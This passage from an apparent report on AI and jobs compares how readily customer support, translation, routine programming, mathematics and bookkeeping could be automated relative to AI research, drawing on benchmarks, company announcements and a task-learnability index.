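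Many customer support questions concern a few subjects, such as late parcels, refunds and forgotten passwords. To answer them, an AI agent reads the company's rules, looks up the customer's account and makes a change if the rules allow it. In τ-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, one language model plays the customer while another does the support work. A program then compares the simulated company's database with what it should contain. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telecoms tasks in a later version of the benchmark.

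Real customers have been harder to satisfy. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. In July, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision.

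Klarna kept its assistant, however, and said in late 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the same year that AI had let his company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The reversals show that some companies cut staff too early, but not that AI does little of the work.

A company can automate most of its conversations and still need most of its staff. Suppose 200 of every 300 conversations are easy and take a person 5 minutes each, while the other 100 take 20 minutes each. The easy ones take 1,000 minutes in total and the hard ones take 2,000. If AI handles all the easy ones, it handles two-thirds of the conversations but saves only a third of the staff's time.

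Customer support was still much more automated in practice than AI research. Klarna's assistant handled most of the company's customer service conversations in 2024, while Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. Conversations and research tasks are different units, but a conversation that the assistant finishes alone is closer to full automation than a research task that Claude leads under supervision.

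### Translation

Machines have done most of the world's translation, measured in words, for at least ten years. Google said in 2016 that its translation service handled more than 100 billion words a day. If a professional translates about 2,500 words a day, the same work would have taken 40 million translators. But nobody would have paid a person to translate most of those words, and professionals still translated contracts, manuals and books.

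AI developers have plenty of translations to train models on. Parliaments and international organisations publish the same documents in several languages, and translation companies store the sentences they have translated alongside the translations. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation.

Checking a translation automatically is harder. A program can count the words it shares with a professional's version, but two good translations may share few words, and a dangerous one may differ from the correct version by a single word, such as "the patient may drive" instead of "the patient may not drive". A language model can judge the meaning instead, but it may misinterpret the same sentences that the translating model did. American rules issued in 2024 require a qualified human translator to review machine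 translations of critical documents in federally funded health care.

Demand for small translation jobs is falling, but so is demand for most other kinds of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports a count of more than 2.2 million projects posted there in 2025. The number of projects fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 20% in translation, 27% in IT and networking, and 32% in writing. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The counts don't show how much of each fall is due to AI, and translation may have fallen less than writing because many clients had switched to machine translation years earlier.

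Freelancers may still have as much work overall when there are fewer small projects. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers reported more work than a year earlier and 15% reported less. Clients had asked 36.6% of them to fix or finish work AI had produced, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI was cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. So part of a translator's job may change from translating to correcting AI translations, just as many AI researchers now correct their agents' code.

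### Routine software development

A research engineer at an AI lab needs nearly all the skills required to add a payment page to a shop's website, and also has to run experiments on scarce chips and interpret confusing results. An AI system that could do the engineer's whole job should therefore be able to do most routine programming, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Ordinary software work can also be hard to automate, as when a company depends on forty-year-old programs that nobody has documented, or a customer can't explain what they want. But these difficulties affect only part of that work, whereas nearly every AI research project includes experiments.

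AI companies get new models slightly earlier than others do, but this would change which work is automated first only if AI became able to do AI research and engineering and another kind of work at almost the same time. Routine programming is probably the work most likely to be fully automated before AI research and engineering, although the output of finished software has so far risen much less than coding speed.

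### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics has a better automatic check than AI research. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

| | Formal proof | Small training run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Usually seconds or minutes | Minutes to hours |
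| Repeating the check | Always gives the same answer | The score varies by chance |
| Larger scale | A proved theorem stays proved | The gain may disappear in a larger model |
| Partial progress | Intermediate results count, but an unfinished proof doesn't prove the theorem | Even a 1% improvement counts |
| What the check leaves out | Whether it is the intended theorem, and whether it matters | Whether the benchmark measures the right thing |

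An agent can still get credit for the wrong result if someone misstates the theorem. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, it returns 0 by default, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. A mathematician who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one she means. If she accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept a proof of no interest.

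This problem also arises in research. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for number 728 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean accepted it. But the original wording was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to decide which version of the problem he had meant. Lean also can't check whether a similar proof already exists.

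Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and such a proof remains uncertain until other specialists or a proof assistant have checked it. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published a test called First Proof, made up of ten questions from their own research. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's answers were likely to be correct, but changed its mind about one after outside experts examined it. In September, the company announced two results about gaps between prime numbers along with GPT-6 Astra. It describes the model as a major advance in mathematics, though this is the developer's own assessment.

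AI could well become better than people at proving theorems before it can do most AI research. That would not automate the whole job of a mathematician, because most research mathematicians work at universities, where they also teach, supervise students and choose which problems are worth years of effort.

### An index of what AI can learn

Instead of comparing a few rivals, Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated how easily AI could learn the tasks of every American occupation through reinforcement learning. The 43.9% of tasks that need a physical body get zero. The other tasks get a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

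1. Verification: can a program check the result, or would experts disagree about it?
2. Simulation: can developers copy the working environment cheaply?
3. Visibility: is all the relevant information available in digital form?
4. Variety: how similar are the cases to each other?
5. Depth: how few decisions depend on earlier ones?
6. Feedback: how soon and how precisely does the agent learn what went wrong?
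7. Tools: can the agent work through text commands?
8. Output: does the work produce something that a person or program can grade?

If S is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

index = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by how important each task is to the job.

The top ten occupations are mostly clerical. In the first version of the paper, data entry scored 71, payroll 66 and bookkeeping 62. In the revised version, computer and mathematical occupations scored highest among the broad groups, at 56.1, ahead of office and administrative support at 53.2. The text gives no separate score for software developers or AI researchers. Several research occupations score below the median when the comparison includes only digital tasks. Tomei and Klein Teeselink give microbiology as an example of work that language models can help with but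 could not easily learn in full.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, assigned the scores. Two other models ranked the occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, though different models can make the same mistakes about a job. The order of the two leading groups is also uncertain, because the first version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored office work above computer work, 49.2 to 47.1.

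Weighting the eight dimensions equally is another problem. A task that scores 1 for verification and 9 on everything else has an average of 8 and an index of 78, higher than data entry, even though nobody could reliably tell whether the work was right. Such tasks are probably rare because most of the dimensions are positively correlated. But in AI research, the hardest decisions are also the hardest to check, so verification may need more than an eighth of the weight.

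The index is therefore decent evidence that clerical work is as easy for AI to learn as computer work in general. It provides little evidence about AI research in particular, and it measures how easily AI could learn a task, not how soon anyone will pay to train AI to do it.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two benchmarks test AI directly on paid work from many occupations, with very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), most of them at OpenAI, had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks for *GDPval* based on their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's. The best model in the original study matched or beat the expert in about 47% of comparisons, and the best in the updated results did so in roughly 74%.

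The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, such as a jewellery design, an advertisement or a floor plan. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A project counts as automated if human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as no worse than the freelancer's. When the benchmark came out, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

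Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes much of the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results to the instructions. GDPval's tasks are detailed and self-contained, while the freelancers' clients often left out details. The Remote Labor Index also includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, which are harder for language models than documents. It excludes customer service and other work that requires contact with the client, so it can't show whether AI is ready to take over customer support.

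Part of the rise to 15.8% may come from better software and bigger budgets. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other new models, and a second agent criticised its work before submission. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. The real cost is lower because many attempts stay below the limit.

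High scores on these benchmarks don't mean that AI can replace people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained limited.

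Neither benchmark can be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates for research tasks, because an AI classifier judges success on those tasks. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automatic judge on freelance projects, the judge gave the newest models success rates two to three times as high as human reviewers did.

### Does research need more than reasoning?

Epoch AI argues that AI will automate a large part of ordinary work before it fully automates research. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to pursue goals without detailed instructions, stay coherent over long projects, and work with images, equipment and other material as well as text. Epoch AI argues that any AI system with all these abilities could already do most other jobs.

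Epoch AI's main example is the medical scientist. It judged that only six of the occupation's 14 tasks could be done by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. GPT-4.5 classified the tasks of 12 research occupations in the same way, and also labeled many as requiring complex software or physical presence.

Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers in this argument because several of their tasks involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, while AI researchers work mostly with code, logs and graphs. The other two requirements fit AI research well. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on their ideas too soon, apparently because they lacked agency and coherence rather than reasoning.

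The argument also assumes that these abilities are general. If research needs at least as much of every ability as bookkeeping does, an AI system that can do research can do bookkeeping too. But bookkeeping requires knowing local tax rules and the menus of a particular accounting program. A model that has never practised with them might fail at bookkeeping even if it runs long research projects well.

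One reply to Epoch AI is that companies will try to automate AI research first, so agents might learn its specific skills before anyone trains them for other work, such as settling insurance claims. This reply is stronger if agents' ability comes mostly from practice on similar tasks rather than from general improvements that help with every job.

Research may also reward raw reasoning more than most jobs do. A researcher who reasons slightly better than others may find a method they all missed, while even much better reasoning would barely change a bookkeeper's accounts. An AI system with brilliant ideas but poor coherence could then be valuable in research as long as people kept its projects on course. That would explain why AI might do a large part of research early, but it doesn't counter Epoch AI's claim about full automation, because people would still be doing some of the work.

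### Evidence that would separate the two views

The clearest test would be to train a model intensively on AI research and then give it other remote jobs it has never practised. If Epoch AI is right, a model that learns to manage a three-month research project should also become much better at planning a conference or closing a company's accounts. If the skills are specific to research, its research scores will rise while its scores on the other jobs barely change.

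Current models give mixed results. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a coding index, but on an adapted version of GDPval it scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 45-point gap means that the weaker side should win about 44% of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)) ≈ 0.44

This suggests that coding and office work don't always improve together. But Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so the result may just reflect less work per task. Astra also beat Sol by 69% to 60% on a benchmark of business workflows.

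The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the view that skills are specific. Models fail more often as software tasks get longer, but their success rate on freelance projects doesn't fall as the projects take a person longer. They can finish some projects that take a professional many hours, yet fail at short ones such as transcribing music. So length and coherence are not the main obstacle in every job.

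Researchers could also compare why agents fail at different kinds of work. If agents fail at research and accounting mainly because they lose track of long projects, solving that problem would help with both. If they fail at accounting because they don't know the accounting software, a company could train them for research without making them much better accountants.

Outsiders might find it harder to see that AI research had been automated than that other work had. If AI replaced most support staff and bookkeepers first, the change would appear in employment statistics, but a lab whose agents ran its research without human direction could keep that secret for months.

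### The reasons compared across occupations

The table applies the reasons for early automation to AI research and seven other kinds of work. The entries are rough judgements about typical jobs.

| Work | Digital | Checkable | Data and expertise | Incentive and pay | Low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yes | Small experiments, but not the largest decisions | Public papers and code; labs' own records and staff | Very high pay; a lead over rivals | Mostly; review and security cause delays |
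| Routine programming | Yes | Often, with tests | Huge public record; AI companies' own staff | High pay; very large market | Mostly |
| Mathematics | Yes | Formal proofs, but not their importance | Public papers; fewer formal proofs | Small market; some prestige | Yes |
| Customer support | Yes | Often, from later complaints and repeat contacts | Very large private records | Low hourly pay; very large total | Mostly; companies answer for mistakes |
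| Translation | Yes | Partly | Very large public and private records | Modest pay | Mostly; some documents need human review |
| Bookkeeping | Yes | Arithmetic, but not every judgement | Large private records | Modest pay; large total | Partly; mistakes can lead to penalties |
| Reading medical scans | Mostly | Sometimes, from later tests | Hospitals' private records | Very high pay | No |
| Court work | Mostly | Citations, but not the quality of an argument | Public judgments; private files | High pay | No |

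"Checkable" is harder to judge for customer support than it looks. No program can say whether a single reply was kind or clear, but a large company can compare thousands of customers. Suppose it sends 23,000 conversations a month to a new model, 1% of Klarna's 2.3 million, and 10% of customers normally have to write again. The typical error in that rate would be

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 23,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

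so the company would probably notice a rise to 10.5%. Its signal is slower than a five-minute training run, but it measures what happens to real customers, whereas a small training run only predicts what a larger model will do.

The records of good support staff are useful too. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers and found that software that suggested replies based on earlier conversations helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved the most. But employers own these records, not AI companies.

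The incentive to automate mathematics is also hard to rate. Few employers would pay much for a proof, but AI companies use mathematical problems to train and advertise their models, so they spend far more on mathematics than the number of mathematicians would justify.

Bookkeeping is difficult to automate because some mistakes may not be found for years. A program can immediately check whether the accounts balance, but a tax inspector may question three years later whether a trip was a business expense. An AI company could train an agent on thousands of old accounts whose outcomes are known, if the firms that hold them agreed. The agent wouldn't need to invent anything new, which is one reason bookkeeping could be fully automated before AI research, even if labs put much less effort into it.
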